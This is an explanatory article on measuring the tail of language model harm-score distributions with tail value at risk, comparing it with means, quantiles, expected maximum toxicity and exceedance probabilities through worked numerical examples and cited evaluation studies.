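# Tail value at risk for language model harm scores: what it measures and how it is estimated

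## What is a harm distribution, and why is its average not enough?

Tail value at risk (TVaR) is the average severity of a stated fraction of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. Finance writers also call it conditional value at risk (CVaR) or expected shortfall. Insurers and bank regulators use it to judge how much capital a firm needs against rare, large losses. Researchers have also applied it to language models. A classifier, another model or a person scores each piece of generated text for harm, with higher scores for more harmful text, and TVaR averages the worst of those scores.

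Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, observes that almost every benchmark of language model safety or quality reports a mean. But a mean toxicity of 0.10 could come from a model that is slightly rude in every response or from one that is vicious in one response in twenty and polite in the rest.

### From a prompt to a harm score

In one of Zhou's examples, the prompt was "We know we've underachieved, but this ...". Mistral-Nemo, an open-weight model with 12 billion parameters, continued it with a sports fan's profane rant about lost matches. Zhou then passed the continuation, without the prompt, to the toxicity classifier Detoxify, which gave this one output a harm score of 0.9951 on a scale from 0 to 1.

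The same prompt could easily have produced a different score. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A different draw early in the response can result in a mild complaint instead of a rant. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token, which is known as greedy decoding. At temperature 1.0, which Zhou used, it draws according to the model's own probabilities. Zhou also applied nucleus sampling, which restricts each draw to the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability.

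Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five random seeds each. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got more than one label across the twenty runs. Repeating each request many more times can reveal much rarer responses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked several models the same 313 harmful questions without any jailbreak (a prompt built to get round safety training). Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. When they sampled 10,000 answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

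So a model does not have a harm score, even on a single prompt. It has a harm distribution: the spread of scores over a stated population of prompts and sampled outputs. In symbols, draw a prompt $x$ from the population, draw an output $y$ from the model given $x$, and let $S$ be the score of $y$. The distribution function

$$F(s) = \Pr(S \le s)$$

gives the share of outputs that score $s$ or less. An evaluator never sees $F$ itself, only a finite sample of scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ from it.

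The same model has a different harm distribution if the stated population of prompts changes. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) treat the probability of a severe output as a property of the model and the prompt distribution together, and they warn against reading their estimates as rates in deployment.

The example prompt above comes from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a dataset to which this caution is very relevant. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues collected 100,000 English sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, taking 25,000 from each of four equal bands of a toxicity scale. They split each sentence in two and used the first half, about twelve tokens long on average, as the prompt. Toxic sentences are fairly rare online, so this sampling includes far more of them than an ordinary sample of web text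 would. Even so, only about 22,000 of the prompts are toxic by themselves, because usually only one half of a toxic sentence is toxic. A harm distribution measured on this set describes how a model continues a deliberately toxic mixture of web text, which may be very different from what a chatbot's users send.

### What gives the score

A scorer is anything that turns an output into a number. Three kinds are common, and their numbers have different meanings.

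Toxicity classifiers are the cheapest option. Detoxify, which Zhou's study uses, is a free set of three classifiers from Unitary, a company that works on detecting harmful content. According to its model page, *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, one of the three, was trained on online comments, including discussions among Wikipedia editors, and up to ten people rated each comment on a scale from "Very Toxic" to "Not Toxic". When a user asked on GitHub, where Unitary publishes the code, whether a higher score means a more toxic comment, the answer was that the scores are probabilities, so a comment with a higher score is not necessarily more toxic.

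The answer compared them with the scores of Perspective API, a service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017 and that Gehman and colleagues used to build and test their dataset. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it is likely to make people leave the conversation. According to the explanation that the GitHub user quoted, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" indicates that eight in ten readers would perceive the comment as toxic.

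Researchers disagree about whether even this reading holds. Gehman and colleagues accept it because Jigsaw had calibrated the classifier, meaning it had adjusted the raw output to behave like a probability. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reject it in *Bye Bye Perspective API*. They point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real body of text, and they conclude that a score does not match prevalence, severity or agreement among annotators. Under both views, the score does not measure how bad the text is, and this matters more for a tail statistic than the disagreement does. For example, a crude swear word that every reader finds rude can score higher than a veiled threat that half of them miss.

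Even so, Perspective is widely used in the literature. Hartmann and colleagues counted 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. After that, nobody will be able to use it to rescore old outputs or add new models to old comparisons.

A judge model comes closer to measuring severity, because an evaluator can ask it to rate severity directly. The judge is a language model that reads the output and rates it by written criteria. Angell and colleagues used a judge that an earlier team had trained for StrongREJECT, the benchmark that supplied their 313 questions. It returns one of five values: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They counted any output at 0.75 or above as harmful, which reduced the severity score to a yes or no. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) uses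 graded scores instead. Three judge models rated every response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information, and the ratings were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Abhishek and colleagues describe the results as intensities of harm and warn against reading them as calibrated probabilities of harm in the world.

Human ratings are the remaining option, and classifiers also depend on them indirectly, since people labelled their training data. But human ratings are expensive. Gehman and colleagues ruled out human annotation because they had at least 80 gigabytes of text to score, though three of the researchers rated 100 GPT-2 outputs by hand and found 80% agreement with Perspective. Any scorer makes some mistakes, and mistakes among the highest scores distort a tail statistic the most.

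### Two models with the same mean

Suppose an evaluator has twenty harm scores from each of two models. Model A produced ten outputs with a score of 0.05 and ten with 0.15. Model B produced eighteen with 0.05, one with 0.20 and one with 0.90.

The mean is the sum of the scores divided by their number:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

Both sums come to 2.0, so both means are 0.10, and a benchmark that reports only the mean shows a tie.

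The tie is correct if scores are proportional to harm and harms add up across users, because then only the total matters. But under those assumptions, one output at 0.90 is as bad as eighteen at 0.05. That is hard to defend with a classifier like Detoxify, because hardly any reader would object to an output at 0.05, and eighteen of them do not amount to one piece of abuse. It is also hard to defend for any harm that people cannot undo or make up for with good behaviour elsewhere.

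Even rare harmful outputs also matter when a model is heavily used. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the model will produce an average of one a day.

Real scores can be far more lopsided than those of Model B. In a pilot run, Zhou sampled one completion from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, for each of 2,000 prompts and scored the completions with Detoxify. The mean score was 0.0027, and the worst tenth averaged 0.0206. The worst 200 completions therefore contributed 0.1 × 0.0206 = 0.00206 to the mean, or about three quarters of it. Even the worst tenth has a low average, so the pilot is not evidence that the model is dangerous.

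An obvious repair is to look at the bad end directly, by means of a quantile. The $p$-quantile is the score that a share $p$ of the outputs do not exceed. To find it in a sample, sort the scores from low to high and walk up the list until at least that share lies at or below the current score. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, use the standard formal version, which in the notation above is

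$$Q(p) = \inf\{s : F(s) \ge p\}$$

where "inf" picks out the smallest score that meets the condition. Value at risk (VaR) is the finance name for a quantile that marks where the tail begins. With a tail level $\alpha$, $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha = Q(\alpha)$. At $\alpha = 0.9$ the tail is the worst 10%, which in a sample of twenty means the top two scores.

For Model A, only half the scores are at or below 0.05, but all of them are at or below 0.15, so its VaR at the 90% level is 0.15. For Model B, eighteen of the twenty scores, exactly 90%, are at or below 0.05, so its VaR is 0.05.

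| | Scores | Mean | VaR at α = 0.9 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | ten of 0.05, ten of 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Model B | eighteen of 0.05, one of 0.20, one of 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

By VaR, Model B looks three times safer than Model A, although it produced by far the worst of the forty outputs. This is because VaR depends only on where the tail starts, not on the scores beyond that point. If the 0.90 were a 1.00, or a harmless 0.06, Model B's VaR at this level would still be 0.05. A stricter level does capture the bad outputs, but VaR rises in jumps, to 0.20 just above $\alpha = 0.9$ and to 0.90 just above 0.95. An evaluator who reports a single level could honestly report 0.05, 0.20 or 0.90, depending on the level chosen.

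TVaR avoids this by averaging over the whole tail beyond $\alpha$. Bank capital rules made the same change, moving from VaR to expected shortfall. Nitsure and colleagues took TVaR from econometrics and mathematical finance and used it to compare language models. They examine the low end of the distribution because higher scores are better in their work, whereas for harm scores the relevant tail is the high end.

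### An earlier worst-case statistic

Language model researchers already had a way to report bad outcomes before TVaR arrived. Gehman and colleagues introduced *expected maximum toxicity* together with their dataset in 2020. For each prompt they sampled 25 continuations, scored them all with Perspective and kept only the highest score. Then they averaged those maxima over the prompts. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual successor, uses the same statistic alongside plain average toxicity. Written out for a set of prompts $P$, with $K$ outputs per prompt and $s_{x,i}$ for the score of output $i$ on prompt $x$, the two are

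$$\text{expected maximum} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} \max_{i} s_{x,i}, \qquad \text{average} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} s_{x,i}$$

The maximum shows behaviour that an average would hide. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-3 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.52, and for half of them at least one of its 25 continuations reached 0.5. But this statistic takes the maximum only within each prompt and then averages across prompts, so a few prompts with highly toxic continuations can have little effect on it when thousands of others have low scores.

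The expected maximum also depends on how many outputs the evaluator draws. Gehman and colleagues showed this by generating 10,000 texts per model without a prompt. They drew $n$ of them at random with replacement, recorded the highest score, and repeated the draw 1,000 times for each $n$. GPT-2's expected maximum was 0.44 for 25 texts and 0.65 for 100, and most of the five models passed 0.9 within 1,000 texts. The same procedure on Model B's twenty scores gives about 0.27 for five draws, 0.63 for twenty and 0.90 for a hundred, with no change in the model. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* draws 10 continuations per prompt where Gehman and colleagues drew 25, so their figures would not be comparable even with the same prompts and scorer. By contrast, the average of a fixed fraction of outputs, such as the worst tenth, settles on one value as the sample grows.

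## What exactly does TVaR measure, and what does it miss?

TVaR is the average of the quantiles above the tail level $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{TVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 Q(u)\,du$$

The integral adds up the quantiles from level $\alpha$ to level 1, and dividing by $1-\alpha$, the width of that range, gives their average. For Model B at $\alpha = 0.9$, the quantile is 0.20 at levels from just above 0.90 up to 0.95, and 0.90 at higher levels. The integral is 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.055, and dividing by 0.1 gives a TVaR of 0.55. Model A's quantile is 0.15 from 0.9 to 1, so its TVaR is 0.15. Model B's TVaR is therefore nearly four times Model A's, even though its VaR is only a third of Model A's.

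In *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) compare VaR and TVaR over the worst cases of an investment portfolio. VaR is the minimum loss among those cases, and TVaR is the expected loss among them. Acerbi and Tasche find it strange that risk managers ask about the minimum so much more often.

### When scores tie

Many descriptions of TVaR define it as the mean of the scores beyond VaR. This shortcut works well if no two outputs share a score near the start of the tail, but it can be very inaccurate if many outputs share the score at which the tail begins. In that case, the result also depends on whether "beyond VaR" includes VaR itself.

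Model B at $\alpha = 0.9$ is such a case. Its VaR is 0.05, and eighteen outputs have exactly that score. The scores strictly above 0.05 are 0.20 and 0.90, which average 0.55, the same as the integral. But all twenty scores are at or above 0.05, so the second version of the shortcut gives the overall mean, 0.10.

That doesn't make "strictly above" the right rule, as other tail levels show:

| α | VaR | Mean strictly above VaR | Mean at or above VaR | TVaR |
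|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 0.96 | 0.90 | none | 0.90 | 0.90 |

At $\alpha = 0.85$, the tail should contain the three worst outputs, one of which scored 0.05, but only two scores are strictly above VaR. At $\alpha = 0.96$, VaR is the highest score, so there are no scores above it to average. Model A has this problem at $\alpha = 0.9$.

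The integral always covers exactly the worst $1-\alpha$ of the outputs, even if that means using part of one. At $\alpha = 0.92$ the tail is 8% of twenty outputs, or 1.6 outputs. It takes in the whole of the output at 0.90 and six tenths of the one at 0.20, so TVaR is (0.90 + 0.6 × 0.20) / 1.6, or about 0.64. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, call this splitting the atom of probability at VaR. They write TVaR as a weighted average of VaR and the mean strictly above it, $M^+_\alpha$:

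$$\mathrm{TVaR}_\alpha = \lambda\,\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha + (1-\lambda)\,M^+_\alpha, \qquad \lambda = \frac{F(\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

For Model B at 0.85, $\lambda$ is (0.90 − 0.85) / 0.15, or one third, and the formula gives 0.05/3 + 2 × 0.55/3 = 0.38. Rockafellar and Uryasev also prove that TVaR is at least the at-or-above mean and at most the strictly-above mean, where the latter exists. All three are equal when no tie occurs at VaR.

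The choice of definition also affects how much the result changes when the level changes slightly. If an evaluator moves the level from 0.900 to 0.901, Model B's at-or-above mean jumps from 0.10 to 0.55 and its strictly-above mean from 0.55 to 0.90, while TVaR rises only from 0.550 to 0.554. Acerbi and Tasche (2002) prove in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that TVaR changes continuously with the level for any distribution.

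They also prove that the average of the worst share of a sample converges to TVaR as the sample grows, even when the sample's VaR doesn't converge. Model B, for example, has a 90% chance of scoring 0.05 on each draw, so the share of 0.05 scores in a growing sample keeps moving slightly above and below 90%. The sample VaR at $\alpha = 0.9$ therefore keeps switching between 0.05 and 0.20, but the average of the worst tenth approaches 0.55.

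Ties hardly matter when a classifier returns scores with many decimal places, because they are rare. But if a judge gives each output one of five scores, VaR is always one of those scores, and many outputs usually share it.

### Several names, and two sign conventions

The name a paper uses doesn't reliably indicate which definition it means. Rockafellar and Uryasev point out that *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath, 1999) suggested the term "tail VaR" for the mean of values at or above VaR. Under that older definition, Model B's tail VaR at 0.9 would be 0.10.

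*Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, an earlier paper by Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), assumes distributions without ties and lists "mean excess loss", "mean shortfall" and "tail VaR" as other names for CVaR. In 2002 they separated the terms, defining mean shortfall as the mean strictly above VaR and mean excess loss as that mean minus VaR, which for Model B is 0.50. "Average value at risk" is an accurate synonym for TVaR, since the integral averages VaR over all levels from $\alpha$ upwards. Rockafellar and Royset use "superquantile" in *Superquantile/CVaR Risk Measures*. Acerbi and Tasche avoid the word "conditional" because, when scores tie, TVaR may not be the mean of the outputs in any range of scores.

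The same confusion occurs in software. A quick test is to run Model B's twenty scores through the code at $\alpha = 0.85$. Code that follows the integral returns 0.38, while code that uses one of the shortcuts returns 0.55 or 0.10.

Sign conventions also differ. Acerbi and Tasche work with profits, so low values are bad, and their $\alpha$ is the size of the tail, so their 0.05 corresponds to 0.95 for harm scores. Setting $X = -S$ and replacing $\alpha$ with $1-\alpha$ gives the same number. Rockafellar and Uryasev treat losses as positive, as we do with harm, but in their 1999 paper they use $\beta$ for the tail level and $\alpha$ for a threshold.

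### TVaR as the result of a minimisation

The 1999 paper is best known for a different way to reach the same number. Pick any threshold $\eta$, and write $(S-\eta)^+$ for the amount by which a score exceeds it, or zero if it does not. Then

$$\mathrm{TVaR}_\alpha = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(S-\eta)^+\right]}{1-\alpha}\right\}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the mean over the harm distribution. For Model B at $\alpha = 0.9$, start with $\eta = 0.05$. Two scores exceed it, by 0.15 and 0.85. The mean excess over all twenty outputs is 1.00/20 = 0.05, and the expression in braces is 0.05 + 0.05/0.1 = 0.55. At $\eta = 0.20$ only one score exceeds the threshold, by 0.70, and the result is 0.20 + 0.035/0.1 = 0.55 again. Thresholds outside this range do worse: $\eta = 0$ gives 1.00, and $\eta = 0.50$ gives 0.70.

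Raising the threshold $\eta$ by a small amount increases the first term by that amount. It also reduces the excess of every output still above the threshold, so the second term falls by the same amount times the share of outputs above $\eta$, divided by $1-\alpha$. The two effects cancel, and the formula reaches its minimum, when exactly $1-\alpha$ of the outputs lie above $\eta$. For Model B that holds anywhere between 0.05 and 0.20, so the minimum is flat over that range, and VaR is the left end of it.

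Rockafellar and Uryasev first proved this for distributions without jumps, and Acerbi and Tasche showed that the minimum also equals the integral when there are ties. This form needs no rule for ties, and a badly chosen $\eta$ can overstate the TVaR of a given set of scores but never understate it. A developer can also use the form to minimise TVaR, by adjusting $\eta$ together with whatever else they control. Rockafellar and Uryasev developed it for choosing investment portfolios, where the problem often reduces to linear programming, a standard and fast kind of optimisation.

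The same formula helps explain a weakness of TVaR. VaR is the threshold that minimises an average penalty, and TVaR is the size of that minimum penalty. Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if some penalty, calculated from a forecast and the observed outcomes, is lowest on average when the forecast is the true value. We can then compare two forecasts of that quantity by their average penalties on fresh data. According to *Coherence and elicitability* (Ziegel, 2013), VaR is elicitable but TVaR is not. So if two teams predict a model's TVaR before release, no penalty on those predictions alone will reliably identify the better one.

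### How much does coherence matter for harm scores?

A large part of TVaR's reputation in finance comes from a property called coherence. Artzner and colleagues proposed four conditions for any sensible measure of risk. Acerbi and Tasche proved that TVaR meets all four whether or not losses tie. VaR does not, and Rockafellar and Uryasev note that neither shortcut mean does either. For two scores $S$ and $T$ of the same outputs, the conditions are

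$$
\begin{aligned}
&\text{monotonicity:} && \mathrm{TVaR}(S)\le\mathrm{TVaR}(T)\ \text{ if } S\le T \text{ for every output}\\
&\text{positive homogeneity:} && \mathrm{TVaR}(cS)=c\,\mathrm{TVaR}(S)\ \text{ for } c>0\\
&\text{translation invariance:} && \mathrm{TVaR}(S+c)=\mathrm{TVaR}(S)+c\\
&\text{sub-additivity:} && \mathrm{TVaR}(S+T)\le\mathrm{TVaR}(S)+\mathrm{TVaR}(T)
\end{aligned}
$$

TVaR is monotonic, so a filter that lowers some harm scores and raises none cannot raise TVaR. A statistic without this property would be unreliable for testing safeguards, because it could rise even when a filter only lowered scores.

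In finance, positive homogeneity and translation invariance describe how measured risk changes when a bank doubles a holding or sets cash aside. A language model has no equivalent of the cash, because no amount of polite text cancels a threat. For harm scores, the two conditions guarantee only that changing units, such as from a 0–1 scale to a 0–100 scale, doesn't affect how two models compare. The comparison can change if a rescaling stretches one part of the scale more than another.

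Sub-additivity, the condition that VaR fails, matters when an evaluator adds up several scores for each output. Suppose 4% of a model's outputs are abusive and score 1 for abuse, a different 4% contain dangerous advice and score 1 for that, and all other scores are 0. At $\alpha = 0.95$, VaR is 0 for abuse and 0 for dangerous advice, since each problem affects fewer than 5% of outputs. But 8% of outputs have a total score of 1, so the VaR of the total is 1, which is more than the sum of the separate VaRs. TVaR is 0.8 for each problem and 1 for the total, which is less than the sum of 1.6. The at-or-above mean also fails here, since it is 0.04 for each problem and 1 for the total. This example adapts one that Acerbi and Tasche give for two risky bonds that never default together. If the same 4% of outputs were both abusive and dangerous, the TVaR of the total would equal the sum, 1.6.

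So a developer who sets a separate TVaR limit for each kind of harm knows that the TVaR of the combined score cannot exceed the sum of the limits. This is useful, but less so than for a bank, because a harm score is not capital and many evaluations use only one score. A regulator who sets capital branch by branch must be sure that the whole bank then has enough, which is one of the main reasons Acerbi and Tasche refuse to call VaR a risk measure at all.

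Sub-additivity applies to adding scores for the same output, whereas mixing models pools different outputs, so it does not guarantee that mixing reduces tail risk. Suppose a service sends half its traffic to Model B, whose TVaR at 0.9 is 0.55, and half to a model whose outputs all score 0.50, which gives it a TVaR of 0.50. In a pool of twenty outputs from each, the worst four scores are one 0.90 and three of 0.50. They average 0.60, so the mixture has a higher TVaR than either model. In general, the TVaR of a pool is never below the weighted average of the separate TVaRs, because the minimisation has to use a single threshold $\eta$ for both models.

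Tasche (2002), in *Expected shortfall and beyond*, describes TVaR as the smallest coherent measure that depends only on the distribution and never falls below VaR. This helps address the worry that TVaR is alarmist, because no other measure with those properties gives a lower number.

### The share of harm that lies in the tail

If scores are never negative, TVaR has a second reading that needs no finance. The mean is the integral of the quantiles from 0 to 1, and $(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{TVaR}_\alpha$ is the part of that integral above $\alpha$. Therefore

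$$\text{tail share of harm} = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{TVaR}_\alpha}{\text{mean}}$$

is the fraction of all measured harm that comes from the worst $1-\alpha$ of outputs. At $\alpha = 0.9$ it is 15% for Model A and 55% for Model B. In Zhou's pilot run with Qwen2.5-3B it was about three quarters. The lowest possible value is $1-\alpha$, here 10%, which occurs when every output has the same score.

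Because the share cannot exceed 1, TVaR cannot exceed the mean divided by $1-\alpha$, which is ten times the mean at $\alpha = 0.9$. The mean in Zhou's pilot was 0.0027, so TVaR could not have been above 0.027 however uneven the scores were, and it was 0.0206. A very low mean therefore rules out a high TVaR at moderate levels of $\alpha$, so the two statistics cannot differ as much as one might expect.

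A model's tail share can rise even when the model improves. If a developer removed all the mild rudeness from Model B, so that its eighteen scores of 0.05 became 0, its TVaR would stay at 0.55 but its tail share would rise from 55% to 100%. The tail share is also meaningful only if a score of 0 represents no harm. Suppose the classifier returns 0.05 for harmless text. Subtracting 0.05 from every score changes Model B's mean to 0.05 and its TVaR to 0.50, and the tail share is again 100%. Evaluators should therefore check what the scorer returns for harmless text before quoting a tail share.

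### Yes/no harm, and the choice of level

TVaR is useful only if harm comes in degrees. Suppose the scorer gives 1 to harmful outputs and 0 to the rest, and a share $p$ of outputs is harmful. If $p$ is smaller than the tail, all the harmful outputs fit inside it and harmless ones fill the remaining space. If $p$ is larger, the tail contains nothing but harmful outputs. So

$$\mathrm{TVaR}_\alpha = \min\left(1, \frac{p}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

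When harm is scored yes or no, TVaR at $\alpha = 0.95$ is the harm rate multiplied by twenty, up to a maximum of 1. Angell and colleagues found a rate of 1.6% for Llama-3.1-8B under greedy decoding, which gives a TVaR of 0.016/0.05 = 0.32. Above 5%, TVaR no longer distinguishes between rates, so a model that is harmful 6% of the time and one that is harmful 60% of the time both have a TVaR of 1. For yes/no harm it is better to report the rate. The shortcuts of averaging the scores at or above the 95th percentile, or only those strictly above it, are also least accurate for this kind of score. At the 1.6% rate, they give 0.016 and 1 instead of 0.32.

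The formula also shows what happens to rare harms on a graded scale. Suppose a model produces something with the maximum score of 1 once in 10,000 outputs. That can add at most 0.0001/0.05 = 0.002 to TVaR at $\alpha = 0.95$, and slightly less if the output it displaces from the tail had a score above 0. The effect depends heavily on the level:

| α | Tail | Most that a maximal harm, once in 10,000 outputs, can add to TVaR | Tail count k in a sample of 10,000 |
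|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 in 10 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 0.95 | 1 in 20 | 0.002 | 500 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 |

If a model gives an answer with the maximum harm score once in every 10,000 answers, it will produce a hundred of them a day at a million answers a day. Those answers would barely raise its TVaR at 0.95, and ordinary sampling error could easily hide the increase.

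Rockafellar and Uryasev mention 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as the levels in common use, but these are conventions for financial losses, and there's no reason to expect them to suit the harms of a language model. It is more sensible to decide how rare an output would still be a concern, given how many people use the model, and set $1-\alpha$ close to that rate. If the tail is much wider than that, ordinary rudeness dilutes the harm of interest. With a stricter level, the estimate depends on very few outputs, as the last column of the table shows. It also makes sense to fix the level before looking at any results. TVaR never falls as $\alpha$ rises, and two models can swap ranks between levels, so someone who picks the level afterwards can often pick which model ranks better.

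### Different tails with the same TVaR

If a Model C produced eighteen outputs that scored 0.05 and two that scored 0.55, its mean is 0.10, its VaR at 0.9 is 0.05 and its TVaR is 0.55. Model B has the same three values, but one of its outputs scored 0.90, while Model C's highest score is 0.55.

TVaR is the average score in the tail. It drops the mean's assumption that harm is proportional to score for outputs outside the tail, but keeps it for those inside, so tail scores of 0.20 and 0.90 count the same as two scores of 0.55. If an output at 0.90 can get somebody killed and one at 0.55 is merely offensive, the first pair should count as worse.

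TVaR also doesn't measure how harmful the outputs below the tail are. If Model B's eighteen mild outputs all rose from 0.05 to 0.20, its mean would more than double to 0.235, but its TVaR at 0.9 would still be 0.55. This is a good reason to report the mean alongside TVaR.

Several levels together reveal more than one. At $\alpha = 0.95$ Model B has a TVaR of 0.90 and Model C stays at 0.55. In principle, the full curve of TVaR against $\alpha$ loses nothing, because one can recover every quantile from the rate at which $(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{TVaR}_\alpha$ changes. Other statistics answer narrower questions about the same tail:

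| | TVaR, α = 0.9 | TVaR, α = 0.95 | Highest score | Share above 0.5 | Buffered probability at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0% | 0% |
| Model B | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 5% | 11.1% |
| Model C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 10% | 11.1% |

The highest score does separate B from C. For a fixed set of scores, TVaR equals the highest score at levels close enough to 1. But the highest score tends to grow with the number of outputs drawn, as the expected maximum did for Gehman and colleagues.

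The exceedance probability is the share of outputs that score above a chosen threshold. It is easy to explain and to turn into a rule, such as "no more than one answer in 10,000 above 0.8", and it is probably the better choice for harms with a clear cutoff. But it counts a score just over the threshold the same as the worst possible score. Model C's exceedance probability is twice Model B's at a threshold of 0.5, but zero at a threshold of 0.8.

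Buffered probability of exceedance is a compromise that grew out of work by Rockafellar and Royset on the safety of engineered structures. It reverses the TVaR calculation by fixing the average of the tail and calculating the tail's size. For Model B, the tail with an average of 0.5 is the worst 11.1% of outputs, made up of the two bad ones and a little over a fifth of one output at 0.05. The buffered probability is always at least as large as the exceedance probability at the same threshold, and unlike that probability it depends on how bad the worst outputs are. If Model B's 0.90 became 1.00, the share above 0.5 would stay at 5%, while the buffered probability would rise to 12.2%.

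## Is it the tail over prompts, over repeated outputs, or over real use?

Model B's twenty scores could come from twenty different prompts or from twenty answers to the same prompt. Its TVaR at 0.9 would be 0.55 either way, but it would describe the model's worst prompts in the first case and its worst answers to a single prompt in the second. Readers therefore can't interpret a TVaR figure unless the evaluator states which prompts they used, in what proportions, how many outputs they sampled for each, and with what settings.

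### Four ways to collect the scores

The design that needs the fewest outputs takes one per prompt. Zhou did this with 30,000 prompts in the main experiment, and Abhishek and colleagues with 901. The tail then consists of the worst prompt-and-output pairs. A high score in it may come from a prompt that the model always handles badly or from one rare output, and the two can't be distinguished from the data. In Abhishek and colleagues' scores, the choice of prompt explained 25.8% of the variance and the choice of model 13.9%. The other 60% includes both random variation between outputs to the same prompt and prompts that only some of the models handle badly.

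Greedy decoding removes most of the random variation between repeated outputs for the same prompt. Eshra and colleagues used it throughout their study of overlong and repetitive responses, so each prompt had one response and their probabilities described only variation among prompts.

An evaluator can also draw several outputs per prompt and pool them. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) repeatedly sampled outputs for about 90 prompts from a safety benchmark, five from each of 18 risk categories, at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. Some models that had similar scores with three outputs per prompt at temperature 0 had substantially different failure rates under the heavier sampling. The paper reports failure rates, but one could calculate TVaR from a similar pool if the outputs had graded scores. The tail would then describe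 the worst outputs over the whole prompt set, as it does with one output per prompt, but the evaluator could also see which prompts they came from. If some prompts have more usable outputs than others, simple pooling gives those prompts more weight, so giving each prompt the same total weight is safer.

A third option is to sample many outputs for one prompt, as Angell and colleagues did with each of their harmful questions. This tail describes what a single request can produce. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B tied under greedy decoding, but after 10,000 answers per question, Qwen had given at least one harmful answer to 63.9% of the questions, about ten percentage points less than Llama.

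Such a result applies to one exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of each question, with no jailbreak attempts. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Llama's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase.

The last design keeps only the worst of several outputs to each prompt. Gehman and colleagues use it for both expected maximum toxicity and the share of prompts with at least one toxic output among 25. *Whispering Experts* (2024) uses the second measure on 5,000 of their prompts, and *Aya Model* (2024) reports both. The highest of $K$ scores is the TVaR of those scores at $\alpha = 1 - 1/K$, because the tail then holds exactly one output. With 25 outputs per prompt, the expected maximum is therefore the average, across prompts, of each prompt's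 TVaR at 0.96.

### Two models with the same pooled tail

Suppose an evaluator gives two models the same 100 prompts, samples 100 outputs per prompt from each model, and scores each output 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not. Model E's outputs are all harmful on one prompt and never harmful on the others. Model F gives one harmful output in 100 on every prompt.

Each model has 100 harmful outputs among 10,000. Their pooled distributions are identical, so every statistic based on them is also identical. At $\alpha = 0.99$ the tail holds 100 outputs, all harmful, so the pooled TVaR is 1 for both.

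If we average the scores within each prompt before taking the tail, Model E has one prompt with a mean of 1 and 99 with a mean of 0. The worst 1% of prompts is that single prompt, so the TVaR of the per-prompt means is 1. For Model F, every prompt has a mean of 0.01, so the TVaR is 0.01.

An evaluator can also reverse the steps, calculating TVaR within each prompt and then averaging over prompts. Model E has a TVaR of 1 on its bad prompt and 0 on the rest, so its average is 0.01. Model F gives one harmful output per prompt, which makes up the worst 1% of that prompt's outputs, so its TVaR is 1 on every prompt and its average is 1.

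| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Pooled TVaR, α = 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| TVaR of the per-prompt means, α = 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Average of the within-prompt TVaRs, α = 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Expected maximum of 25 new outputs per prompt | 0.01 | 0.22 |

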